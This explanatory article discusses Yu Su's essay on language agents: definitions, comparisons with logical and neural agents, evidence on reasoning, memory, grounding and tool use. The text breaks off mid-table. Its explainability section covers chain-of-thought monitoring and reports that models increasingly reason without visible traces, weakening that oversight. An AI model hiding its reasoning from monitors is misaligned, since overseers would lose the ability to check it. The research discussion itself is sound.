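# Yu Su's Essay "Language Agents: a Critical Evolutionary Step of Artificial Intelligence"

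## The essay and its definition of a language agent

*Language agents: a critical evolutionary step of artificial intelligence* (2023) is an essay by Yu Su, a computer scientist at Ohio State University. It is about AI systems that use a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to carry out tasks such as querying a database, operating a website or directing a robot. These systems drew a great deal of attention in 2023. Su argues that their use of language, both to think and to communicate, separates them from earlier AI agents, and he proposes calling them "language agents".

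Su published the essay on Substack, a blogging platform. His own citation entry gives only the month, September 2023, but Hou's *awesome llm powered agent*, a reading list on the code-sharing site GitHub, dates it to 5 September. On his homepage, *Yu Su (苏煜)*, Su calls it his first blog post. He had planned a short piece, but the essay covers memory, tools, reasoning, robots and risk. It cites other work as a survey article does, but reports no new experiments. Su warns that the discussion is "heavily opinionated" and that many of his opinions are "bound to be speculative".

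His example of the public mood is Auto-GPT, an open-source attempt to make OpenAI's GPT-4 pursue goals on its own. In about four months, Auto-GPT had collected over 145,000 stars (roughly, public bookmarks) on GitHub, which made it the fastest-growing project on the site and the 25th most-starred overall. Su adds that the program had many known and sometimes serious limitations.

Before turning to language agents, Su worked for years on getting computers to act on ordinary language. In 2018 he joined Microsoft's Semantic Machines team, where he worked on the conversational interface of Microsoft Outlook, and in 2020 he started at Ohio State. In 2023 he and his colleagues released Mind2Web, a dataset for building and testing agents that operate real websites. It contains more than 2,000 tasks from 137 sites, according to Su's 2023 slides, *Language agents*.

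### Language models, agents and the loop between them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. Given "the kettle is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training a model to predict text now uses more than ten trillion word fragments, according to *Lecture 01* (2025), notes on a lecture by the researcher Yann Dubois. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to give the answers people prefer. *Language Agents* (Moussa, 2025) outlines both of these steps for students at Ohio State. By itself, an LLM only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot look anything up or send an email.

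The word "agent" is much older than LLMs. Su takes it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's classic textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They apply it to anything that one can regard as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition is broad enough to include both thermostats and people.

A developer turns an LLM into an agent by writing a program that connects the model to an environment. Suppose, as in Su's example, that a user wants to know how their average weekly sleep has changed over six months. The program gives the model the request and a description of what it can use, such as a database and a tool that runs Python code. The model writes that it needs the raw records first, then writes a database query. The program runs the query and adds the records to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes Python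 code to average the records by week, the program runs it and adds the averages to the text, and the loop continues until the model has a chart to show. Each pass through this loop consists of an observation, some reasoning and an action.

The reasoning step is optional, though much of Su's definition depends on it. In the simplest design, the model goes straight from what it has observed to the next action. *Language Agents*, a tutorial paper by Su, Yang and colleagues (2024), contrasts this with approaches such as ReAct, in which the model first writes out intermediate reasoning about what the last observation means, what the plan is, and how to recover if something went wrong. *Agent Foundations*, a set of slides from UMD Huang Lab drawn from the same tutorial, classes such reasoning as an action that updates the model's working text but does not affect the outside world. Because the model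 reads this text before it acts again, the reasoning can change its next action.

### Two formulations

Su describes his subject in two ways. He opens with autonomous agents that take instructions in language and carry out a wide range of complex tasks, either in the real world or in a simulation. Two paragraphs later, he suggests the name "language agents" for "AI agents capable of using language for thought and communication", since language is "their most salient trait". He did not coin the name, which had appeared in paper titles since at least July 2022. In a footnote, he explains that by language he means mostly natural language, but also programming languages.

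Su's definition of a language agent has shifted. His 2023 slides put the instruction-following sentence under the heading "Definition", with the extra words "usually powered by large language models", and introduce thought and communication on the next slide to explain what is new. The tutorial paper includes both, in the same order. Su's 2024 slides, *A holistic and critical look at language agents*, drop the instruction-following sentence. They list instruction following as one of the things that language makes possible, and replace "thought" with "reasoning".

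The two formulations pick out different things. Instruction following is a matter of behaviour, and one can test it from outside by giving a system various instructions and watching what happens. Thought and communication are a matter of means: one has to know how the system got from the instruction to the action. That makes the thought-and-communication formulation narrower where it counts, because a system might obey command after command without a word of intermediate reasoning. (It is looser in one respect. Nothing in it requires that the agent's tasks be diverse, or that anyone give it instructions at all.)

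Su's argument that these agents mark a new stage of AI also depends on this formulation, because taking orders in English was not new in 2023, as his own work on Outlook shows. He uses communication to explain some things, above all the popularity of ChatGPT. But he appeals to thought in language, which he calls "equally important and perhaps more unique", to explain why the new agents can combine information from very different sources and plan several steps ahead without a programmer laying out the steps.

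### Hard cases

Su gives a neural network that has learned to play an Atari video game as an example of the previous generation of agents. It is an agent because it perceives a screen and acts on a game, but both formulations of the definition clearly exclude it because it neither takes instructions in language nor thinks in it.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, is a harder case for Su's definition. The program moved blocks in a simulated world in response to typed English commands, and could answer questions in English about what it had done and why. So it communicated in language and followed instructions, though hardly diverse ones. Its reasoning ran on procedures that Winograd had written in a programming language. If programming languages count as language, as they do in Su's footnote, then perhaps SHRDLU thought in language too, a result Su surely does not want.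 But outside the short definition, Su adds that the new agents reason in a way that is both explicit and "non-programmed", and the definition needs this qualification to exclude SHRDLU. SHRDLU's reasoning was explicit but programmed, and Su's later scheme would place it among the logical agents, which work by formal inference.

A chatbot without tools may not be an agent at all. If it writes out its reasoning before it replies, it uses language for both thought and communication, but whether it has an environment depends on whether a conversation counts as one. Shunyu Yao, who co-wrote the tutorial paper with Su, takes a broad view. *Lecture 02* (2024), notes on one of his lectures, describes even ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from 1966, as a "text agent". Su's 2024 slides suggest a narrower view, with a diagram in which a language model takes in and produces text, while an agent also has perception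 and action. Su does not say whether a chatbot without tools is an agent, and Russell and Norvig's notion of an agent is too broad to settle the question.

A robot that follows spoken commands but does not reason in words is an awkward case for Su, because his 2023 slides list a very similar system, RT-2, as an example of a language agent. RT-2 is a robot-control model from Google DeepMind that, in its basic form, turns a camera image and a command directly into movements, with no written reasoning in between. It satisfies the instruction-following formulation but seems to fail the thought-and-communication formulation. The essay also describes direct mapping from perception to action as the traditional method that language agents improve on. Either RT-2 does not belong on the list, or "using language for thought" covers more than writing thoughts down.

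The broader reading has some support. Su credits LLMs with an internal "linguistic representation" that they acquire from text, and one might say that a model using this representation is thinking in language even when it writes nothing. The last case is an agent that reasons only in internal vectors, the lists of numbers that a neural network passes from layer to layer. Su's 2024 slides suggest that it would not count as a language agent, because he describes reasoning there as generating tokens (words or word fragments) in an "inner monologue" and assigns inference hidden in a network's parameters to the earlier neural agents.

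Yet Su also treats hidden inference as part of the study of language agents. *memory reasoning and planning of language agents* (2025), a write-up of a lecture he gave, describes experiments in which a small network of the same general design as an LLM learned to join two facts without writing any intermediate steps. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", such a network can give the birth year of Barack's wife in a single step. The skill appeared only after very long training, and it did not extend to facts that had never appeared together in that training. Su's definition doesn't settle whether this counts as reasoning in language. That is probably its most serious gap, because the benefits he claims for thought in language include that it is explicit and that people can follow it.

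### LLM-first and agent-first

By 2024 Su had a further reason to care about the definition. In his slides from that year, he contrasted enthusiasts such as Bill Gates, who called agents the biggest revolution in computing since the graphical interface, with critics who said that "current agents are just thin wrappers around LLMs". These critics see an agent as little more than a model with a prompt, a loop and a new name.

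Su traces the dispute to two views of what an agent is. The LLM-first view starts with a language model and adds parts to make it an agent, largely through prompts and engineering. Chen (2024) gives a fair example of this approach in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, where LLMs are the "primary controllers" with auxiliary modules around them. The agent-first view, which Su favours, starts with an agent in the textbook sense and integrates an LLM into it so that the agent can use language for reasoning and communication. All the old problems of agent research then remain, including perception, planning and world models (an agent's means of predicting what its actions will lead to), and researchers have to revisit them using LLMs.

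The difference affects where designers look for ideas. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) closely fits the agent-first view. It describes, for instance, how designers have borrowed from the Rational Speech Acts model, a theory from cognitive science in which a speaker chooses what to say by reasoning about how a listener will interpret it. Designers who only asked which parts an LLM lacks would be unlikely to arrive at that design.

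Su's choice of the name "language agent" follows from the agent-first view. He prefers it to "LLM agent" because he considers the use of language essential, and an LLM may turn out to be only one means to it. The field might move beyond LLMs in a few years and would still need agents that can understand and produce language. He also prefers it to "multimodal agent", although many of these systems process images, because language is "still doing the heavy lifting", namely the reasoning and the communication. The first argument seems right as a conceptual point, but the second is an empirical claim that Su's own slides complicate. For agents that work from screenshots, he names visual grounding (finding the right spot on the screen to click) as the bottleneck. Planning caused most of the remaining errors only after his group had trained a separate model for grounding.

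The agent-first view answers the charge of thin wrapping when that charge is aimed at the whole idea of a language agent. If the agent is a larger design in which the LLM supplies one capability, then "wrapper" is the wrong description, and a poor system is one whose design neglects planning or memory. *LLM_log #020* from datahacker.rs, another write-up of Su's lecture, concedes that the charge is "essentially correct" within the LLM-first view.

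The agent-first view does not establish that any particular agent is more than a wrapper. Auto-GPT's code was the same under either view. WebDreamer, a web agent from Su's group, is one of his main examples of the agent-first approach. When asked to buy the cheapest 512-gigabyte disk in a shop's data storage category, it considers three possible moves, predicts the page each would lead to, and scores the results. Clicking "Electronics" scores 0.8, clicking "Office Products" 0.4 and typing "Disk" into the search box 0.1, so it clicks "Electronics". This is planning with a world model, a classical idea, and Su reports that it is more accurate than having the model pick the next click directly. That is decent evidence that the design around a model matters. But WebDreamer's world model is itself an LLM prompted to predict the next page, so a critic could call the agent a more elaborate wrapper.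 The agent-first view provides no way to measure how much of an agent's success comes from the LLM and how much from everything else.

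## Why Su counts language agents as a new stage of AI

In his title, Su calls language agents a "critical evolutionary step". His reasons can be reconstructed roughly as follows. The agent is one of the oldest ideas in AI, so something else must have changed by 2023, and Su thinks it was the use of language. Communicating in language widens the range of problems an agent can take on, and thinking in language lets it plan explicitly, in ways nobody programmed in advance. Language also multiplied intelligence in human evolution. Su adds that developing and understanding language agents is a "necessary step" towards more general AI.

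Agents are an old idea, but LLMs brought at least two new things at once: the ability to use language and a vast amount of knowledge absorbed from text. Su's argument holds only if the use of language explains a good part of the resulting progress.

### Language for communication

Su's main example is ChatGPT. In a footnote, he says that its core abilities were probably not much better than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and that its popularity surprised even OpenAI. Arguably, the difference was that ordinary people could talk to it. If he is right, a better interface made an existing technology wildly popular, but that popularity is not evidence that the model could solve harder problems.

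Su's claim that language is "truly the universal interface" is more about the range of tasks an agent can take on. Someone who can describe a task in English doesn't need to learn a command language or collect training data, so an agent that understands English can attempt tasks its developer never thought of. Su also expects that agents able to talk to each other will form much more advanced multi-agent systems.

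Natural language may not be the best medium for that last purpose. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game in which one agent describes one of ten images and another has to pick it out. When told to invent a concise code, the agents did better than with ordinary language on flags and everyday photographs, but not consistently on computer-generated geometric scenes. With descriptions of about ten characters, accuracy on the flags was 89% with the code and 79% without it. This does little to weaken Su's argument, because an interface can be universal without being the most efficient one for every job. The agents also had to understand ordinary language to follow the instruction to invent a code.

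### Language for thought and the three generations

Su describes older agents as doing any reasoning implicitly in the network's parameters, which ties them closely to the situations in their training data. A language agent can reason in text, which is also a common format for very different kinds of information. This lets the agent in Su's sleep-tracking example combine database records with the output of a Python program without a human programmer's help. Su admits that agents were still "very unstable" at this in 2023, but he considers the mere possibility "a significant advance".

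The essay contains no worked-out history of agents. In it, Su mentions only "previous generations" that learn a pre-defined task through repeated training. His comparison of three generations comes from his 2024 talks, where Su rates them like this:

| | Logical agent | Neural agent | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Low: only what its formal language can state | Medium: anything a fairly small neural network can encode | High: almost anything, especially what people can put into words |
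| Reasoning | Logical inference: sound, explicit, rigid | Inference in the network's parameters: stochastic, implicit, rigid | Inference in language: fuzzy, semi-explicit, flexible |
| Adaptivity | Low: limited by the knowledge that people enter | Medium: learns from data, but needs a lot of it | High: strong prior knowledge from LLMs, plus language use |

Expressiveness here means roughly how much an agent can represent, and adaptivity means how easily it copes with something new. The ratings are Su's judgements, not measurements, and they do not all favour the language agent. A logical agent's inferences are sound, meaning that its conclusions must be true if its premises are, while a language agent's are fuzzy, so one might still prefer a logical agent for a task such as railway signalling.

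Su's switch from "thought" to "reasoning" mostly makes the claim narrower and easier to test. He also now writes "semi-explicit" where the essay had "explicit", which is a more important change. His slides do not explain the new word, but it is easy to defend, because the model writes down some of its reasoning and the network does the rest internally as it picks each word. The change also weakens his argument, because explicit reasoning was part of what was supposed to make these agents new. Su did not draw that conclusion, and for a tutorial in November 2024 he and his co-presenters still described language agents as "qualitatively different" from logical and neural ones.

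### Language use or pretraining?

The table also shows the main weakness in the causal premise. Su attributes the high adaptivity of language agents to "strong prior from LLMs + language use", and the strong prior is what the model learned in pretraining. A critic could argue that pretraining explains nearly everything, that the new agents are better because their models learned how kitchens, shops and databases work, and that the words they write along the way are a by-product.

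One way to test this is to have a single pretrained model act with and without written reasoning. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent moves around a simulated house doing chores, such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. The researchers played some example games themselves and wrote down their thoughts at important points, such as when they finished one part of the job and had to begin another. They put two of these examples in each prompt. For the comparison, they used the same examples with the thoughts deleted.

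The model then played 134 new games. With the best of six prompts, it succeeded in 71% of them when it wrote out thoughts and 45% when it did not. The worst of the six prompts with thoughts reached 48%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million real products, the model bought a fully suitable item for 40.0% of 500 requests with thoughts and 30.1% without. The gains were much smaller for looking things up in Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on Fever, a set of claims to check. On HotpotQA, the model did slightly better, at 28.7%, when it answered from memory, without thoughts or searches.

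These scores are long out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful. Both conditions used the same pretrained model, so pretraining alone cannot explain the difference. The content of the thoughts seems to matter too. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to describing the situation and what remained to be done, the best success rate in ALFWorld fell from 71% to 53%.

The comparison cannot show that written reasoning separates language agents from earlier ones, because both versions were LLMs. Yao and colleagues also used earlier agents as baselines. In ALFWorld, an agent called BUTLER had learned from 100,000 expert games for each type of task, and its best success rate was 37%. The LLM without thoughts beat it after seeing two examples. In WebShop, an agent that had learned from 1,012 human demonstrations managed 29.1%, about the same as the LLM without thoughts after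 one example. The LLM could therefore pick up a new task from one or two examples without writing thoughts. This ability, which is mainly what Su means by "adaptivity", came from pretraining in these experiments, and written reasoning then raised the success rate.

The two causes also depend on each other. On HotpotQA, smaller versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct prompts than with any of the three alternatives, and ReAct became their best method only after further training on 3,000 examples. A model apparently has to be good with language before reasoning in text helps it.

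*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes *ReAct*'s success in tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to the mixing of reasoning with action. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. Similarity alone cannot explain *ReAct*'s original 26-point gain in ALFWorld, since the prompts with and without written reasoning contained the same example games. But the thoughts in those examples came from people solving the same type of chore, so the model may have been filling in a template more than working out a plan. If so, the gain is a poor guide to how much written reasoning helps on a new kind of task.

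In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained small networks from scratch to carry out missions in a grid of rooms, such as finding a box behind a locked door. The networks learned from a million demonstrations by a hand-coded solver. The researchers translated the solver's aim at each step into an English "thought", such as "open red door to explore". One network learned to imitate both the thoughts and the actions, while another, with almost the same design, learned only the actions. The network trained on thoughts learned faster and did better in new rooms, and its lead grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

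This is good evidence that written thoughts can help an agent that has no pretrained knowledge. It is weaker evidence that language itself helps, because the thoughts also gave the network information about the solver's aims, and a numbered code for each aim might have worked just as well. Hu and Clune's network is also hard to place in Su's table, because it uses English for instructions and thoughts as a language agent does, but it is small and has no knowledge of anything outside its grid. The evidence best supports a modest version of Su's claim, that written reasoning adds something to what pretraining provides, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

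### The evolutionary analogy

Su likens earlier AI agents, which learned one task by repetition, to nonhuman animals. Mice can learn a maze, pigs can learn to play a video game, and even worms show long-term learning, but human intelligence far exceeds theirs. Su attributes much of this difference to language, which lets people think about what might have happened or might yet happen, hold on to passing thoughts, tell others what they believe, and pass knowledge down through generations.

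Su concedes that "humans (and other animals) can think without language", and gives the example of infants, who can reason about physical objects before they can speak. This is hard to reconcile with his phrase "necessary step". If some reasoning does not need language, the analogy does not rule out a general AI without language. It can at most support the claim that language helps a great deal.

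Some cognitive scientists doubt even that, at least for thought. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is primarily a tool for communication and "only reflects, rather than gives rise to, the signature sophistication of human cognition" (quoted in Daniel Rothschild, *Language and Thought*, 2025). If they are right, an agent's inner monologue has no special importance, and only half of Su's list holds, namely telling others what one believes and handing down knowledge. The closest thing to this in AI is pretraining, in which a model takes in what people have written over centuries.

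Rothschild defends a larger role for language, citing LLMs as evidence. He observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many different subjects are those trained extensively on language, while systems that recognise faces or play Go excel at one kind of task. He argues that language leaves out irrelevant detail, so there are far fewer possibilities to consider and predicting what comes next is much easier. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. A system that learned to reason about physics and human behaviour from video alone would show that he is wrong.

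Rothschild's argument helps Su, but less than it might seem to. It is compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that no form of thought tested so far requires language, because Rothschild holds only that language makes some inferences much easier. He thinks LLMs show that learning from language can transform a mind, but he is cautious about concluding that it transformed ours, because humans seem to have had concepts such as object, agent and cause before they had words for them. One could add that evolution gave language to animals that could already see, move and plan, whereas developers start with a language model and add those abilities afterwards.

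Su faces a further problem. Rothschild points out that an LLM cannot learn a language without also learning a great deal about the world, so his evidence does not separate the two explanations any better than Su's does. His evidence also concerns training on language, not thinking aloud, so an LLM that gave a good answer immediately would support Rothschild's view just as well as one that first wrote out a page of reasoning.

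### Does reasoning in words make agents explainable?

Su claims that explicit reasoning "greatly enhances" an agent's explainability. People can read written thoughts, unlike a network's parameters, but a written thought explains an action only if it helped cause the action and the model did the important part of its reasoning in writing.

There is some evidence that agents' written thoughts influence their actions. Yao and colleagues found that a person could correct an agent's behaviour by editing its thoughts partway through a task. Hu and Clune could stop nearly all of their agent's unsafe actions in advance by monitoring its plans. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity for AI safety, since an overseer can check written thoughts for signs of bad intentions. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity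 may be fragile.

One reason for caution comes from a 2024 study by Su's own group, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues), which he co-wrote. His lecture example about Barack's wife draws on this study of implicit (unwritten) reasoning. The researchers trained a small network from scratch to combine pairs of made-up facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included all the individual facts but only some of the combinations. The researchers then tested the network on two kinds of new combination. Some joined facts that had already appeared in other combinations, and the rest joined facts that had appeared only on their own.

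After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned its training data almost perfectly but had never got more than 9.2% of the first kind of test right, so it had mostly memorised. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps its accuracy on these combinations was nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". The network never succeeded on facts it had only seen singly, even after two million steps.

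Wang and colleagues looked inside the network to find out why. Its lower layers retrieve the first fact (who the wife is) and its upper layers retrieve the second (when she was born). The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the second fact, but training stores one there only if that fact has already been the second step in some combination. In a comparison task, such as deciding which of two people is older, the network retrieves both ages at the same time in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. After long training, it succeeded on unfamiliar comparisons as well.

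The study also included a harder comparison task, which required searching through a large number of connected facts. The small network, after extended training on those facts, got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time, had the facts in their prompts and did about as well as guessing or worse. Asking them to reason in words lowered their scores, in Gemini's case from 37.3% to 12.0% when its prompt contained only the relevant facts. The comparison was uneven, since only the small network had trained on the facts. When the large models did reach the right answer by reasoning in words, most of that reasoning was wrong. This matters more for explainability, because someone reading it would have come away with a false account of how the model got there.

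The paper acknowledges that made-up facts and small networks do not closely match practice, and in 2024 even the best LLMs were poor at implicit reasoning. They have since improved. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of this to pretraining, because models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their steps. Written reasoning can still help such a model, but it is becoming a less complete record of how the model reached its answer. The improvement also comes from the "strong prior" in Su's table, and it makes the agents' reasoning more implicit, which is how he describes earlier neural agents.

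## Memory, understanding, tools and risk in the essay's account

### Memory

An LLM stores what it learned in pretraining in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Su compares them to the connections between brain cells and regards them as the main part of a language agent's long-term memory. The agent's working memory consists of its context, which is the text available to the model at a given moment, and the mechanism that processes this text. For example, when an agent uses Python to analyse someone's sleep records, the records are in its context and its knowledge of Python is in its weights.

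Su offers this partly as a correction to Lilian Weng, an AI researcher who had published a blog post on agents that June. Weng (2023) matches short-term memory with in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from its context) and long-term memory with an external vector store. Such a store keeps each piece of text with a list of numbers that represents what the text is about. To retrieve text for the agent, the program turns the agent's request into numbers too and fetches the closest matches.

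Su calls this mapping plausible but disagrees with both parts of it. He prefers to call the context "working memory" because the model also reasons over its contents, much as people reason over what they hold in mind. The correction is small, since Weng gives "working memory" as another name for short-term memory and says people need it to learn and reason.

The disagreement about long-term memory matters more. Su doesn't think a vector database is much like human long-term memory, most of which is structured and highly interconnected. A language model's weights are closer, because they hold a whole system of language along with many facts and concepts. But he admits that nobody has a satisfactory way to update them precisely. If a company appoints a new chief executive, it is trivial to add this to a database, but very hard to change it in the weights, along with everything that follows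 from it, without disturbing anything else. So Su settles for a combination in which the weights hold skills and general knowledge, and a vector database holds recent facts and a record of the agent's own past. He adds that both need significant improvement before they come close to human memory.

Su's mapping is probably the better comparison with people, but Weng's is closer to how developers talk. IBM, for example, says developers often build an agent's long-term memory from databases, knowledge graphs or vectors. Su's group has also worked on the external store. His 2024 slides present HippoRAG, a system modelled on a theory of how the hippocampus, a part of the brain, indexes memories. In one example, someone asks which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. One passage says that Thomas teaches at Stanford, and another says that he studies Alzheimer's. An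 ordinary vector store may return passages about other Stanford professors and other Alzheimer's researchers, because neither passage about Thomas matches the whole question. HippoRAG keeps an index of people, places and topics with links between them, so it can find Thomas through his links to both Stanford and Alzheimer's. According to the slides, it is 10 to 30 times cheaper than a method that searches repeatedly, and finds the relevant passages at least about as well. HippoRAG partly provides the interconnected memory that Su found missing from vector stores, but it doesn't make the weights any easier to update.

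### The textual twin world

Su says he used to think, roughly, that an LLM might store many facts about apples and still not understand what an apple is, because nothing connects its words to the physical world. In the essay he is "inclined to believe" an alternative that he calls the textual twin world theory, although it is really a hypothesis.

Su gives the example of an apple. An LLM may have learned that an apple is a round fruit with red, green or yellow skin and crisp, juicy flesh, and that it belongs to the genus *Malus*. It may also have learned the concepts in that description, such as that red is a colour in the visible spectrum, and the concepts used to describe those in turn. Su suggests that this web of concepts may be "largely isomorphic" to the physical world, or have largely the same structure. Each concept would then have so many connections that only one thing in the world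 could fit it, and the model could understand "apple" without ever seeing one. He adds in a footnote that text might have this structure because people wrote it from their experience of the world.

Su claims that contact with the world may not be necessary for learning most concepts. He makes an exception for much of what people know how to do but can't easily put into words, such as riding a bicycle or playing basketball well. He also thinks such contact could make learning far more efficient, possibly by orders of magnitude. He compares pretraining to learning about the world in the third person, from what others have written, whereas a robot could learn in the first person, by doing something and seeing what happens.

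The best-known argument against this position predates the essay and comes from Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* argues that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. The paper defines meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, written as a set of pairs (e, i). To understand an expression e is to work out the intent i behind it. Bender and Koller argue that because intents concern things outside language, text alone doesn't contain enough information to recover the relation.

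They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It also can't help when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. When Bender and Koller tried a version of that emergency on GPT-2, an early LLM, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" instead of offering advice.

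Today's chatbots would give a far more useful answer, but their success neither refutes Bender and Koller's argument nor confirms Su's hypothesis. Bender and Koller allow that a system can learn some meaning if its training data contains more than form. They accept, for example, that Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these would have partial grounding. Current models have also trained on human ratings, and often on images, so they have not learned from form alone.

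The deeper disagreement is about whether a web of definitions is enough for understanding. Bender and Koller cite Stevan Harnad's comparison with trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Su's apple example looks very much like that dictionary, but his answer, in effect, is that a large enough dictionary has a structure that fits only one world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) takes a position in between. It holds that text contains the relations between concepts, including which are similar and how they combine, but not the content of those concepts. A model could learn that crimson is closer to red than to green without learning what red looks like. Su's hypothesis is quite plausible if understanding a concept means placing it correctly among others, but if it means being able to pick an apple out of a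 bowl of fruit, he still has to explain how the words connect to things in the world.

Researchers can at least measure how well the structures match. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs rate about 4,442 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, did not directly involve the senses. Others measured how much people experience the thing through, for example, smell or moving their torso. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no sign that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six of these sensory and movement results came from GPT-4, which was also trained on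 images.

The result for movement fits Su's bicycle exception. The result for the senses is harder to reconcile with his account, because redness, crispness and juiciness make up much of his description of an apple. But a model may know what apples are and still be bad at guessing how people rate their own sensations. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do.

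Another way to test the match is to compare language models with vision models. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) took 1,024 images with captions. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then measured the share that coincided. The average overlap was 0.135, where chance would give about 0.01. When they searched among 15 million examples instead, the overlap fell to 0.008. This is still hundreds of times better than chance, but it means that the two models had almost no close neighbours in common. For a picture of a car, the closest matches in a vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

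*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) gives somewhat more support to the idea of a twin. With detailed captions written by people, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge also matched a vision model more closely, with a correlation of 0.66. The best text-and-image pairs scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These results still make "largely isomorphic" look too strong for the fine detail, where Su needs it if the web is to single out one thing, although a vision model isn't the physical world and a language model that groups cars by make isn't wrong.

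### Tools and the sleep-data example

Su's case for agents doesn't depend on the twin world, because an agent can look things up. In his example of a user's weekly sleep averages, the agent has to choose the right systems and convert data between formats, which a programmer would once have done by hand.

Su lists three uses for tools. They can supply current or specialised information, as the database does, or add an ability the model lacks, such as exact arithmetic. They can also let the agent act on the world. The sleep example would include this third use only if the user asked the agent to email the chart to a doctor.

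Su judges tool use by flexibility and robustness. Flexibility is how easy it is to add a new tool. If the user buys a different sleep tracker, a flexible agent can read a description of the new database and keep working. Robustness means using the right tool at the right time in the right way. An agent that is not robust might count nights with no data as zero hours of sleep, and the error would be easy to miss because the query would still run and the chart would look normal.

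In 2023 Su saw meaningful progress on flexibility but thought that no existing system was robust enough. One remedy from his group, shown in his 2024 slides, was to have a model practice by generating requests that a tool might serve, such as whether it will snow in Iowa in a week, then trying them out and reviewing the results. The group then trained models on the resulting examples. Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, went from 30.1% correct to 76.8%, which still left nearly a quarter of requests wrong. GPT-4 without such examples scored 60.8%.

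### Two senses of grounding

To choose the right query, an agent has to connect the user's words to what is actually in the database. Su calls this grounding language to an environment, and his 2023 slides give a formula for it. Given an utterance u and an environment E, the agent needs a policy π that produces a plan p:

$$\pi: (u, E) \rightarrow p \quad \text{such that} \quad [\![u]\!]_E = [\![p]\!]_E$$

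The double brackets stand for denotation, what an expression refers to in that environment. In the sleep example, u is the user's question, E is the database and the other tools, and p is the query plus the program. The plan is right if it yields the figures the user asked for. Another example in the slides is the question "What is the latest released computer emulator developed in Java?" The plan is to take all the computer emulators, keep those written in Java and return the most recently released one. For the command "Bring me a cup of coffee", the plan is a series of movements, beginning with a left turn.

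The formula defines success in only one environment. If a database contains only one emulator written in Java, a plan that ignores the words "latest released" returns the right answer and satisfies the formula, but the same plan will fail as soon as someone adds a second Java emulator.

Su's group has also argued that a language model shouldn't always write the plan, because that requires knowledge of both the grammar of the query language and the contents of the environment. In the group's system Pangu, a conventional program searches the database and proposes valid plans, and the language model only scores them. For a question about who has coached an ice hockey team in Canada, the model might have to choose between a plan that looks up hockey coaches and one that looks up cricket coaches. Pangu raised the best score from 34.3 to 62.2 out of 100 on one set of questions that differed in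 kind from the training examples, but the gain on another set was less than a point.

Su also uses "grounding" to describe whether an agent's output is supported by its context. Some search engines write answers and cite web pages as support, but Su notes that researchers had often found these citations unreliable. Grounding gets harder when the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

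*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Su co-wrote, tested this on eight models. The researchers first had each model answer questions from memory and write a passage supporting its answer. They then had ChatGPT write an equally fluent passage supporting a different answer. For instance, if a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, the new passage might support Jeff Dean instead. The researchers dropped cases where a passage did not support its answer or the model's own answer was unstable, then asked the questions again with various mixtures of passages in the prompt.

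On questions about people, places and works, the models kept their original answers this often, leaving out the cases where they said they were uncertain:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
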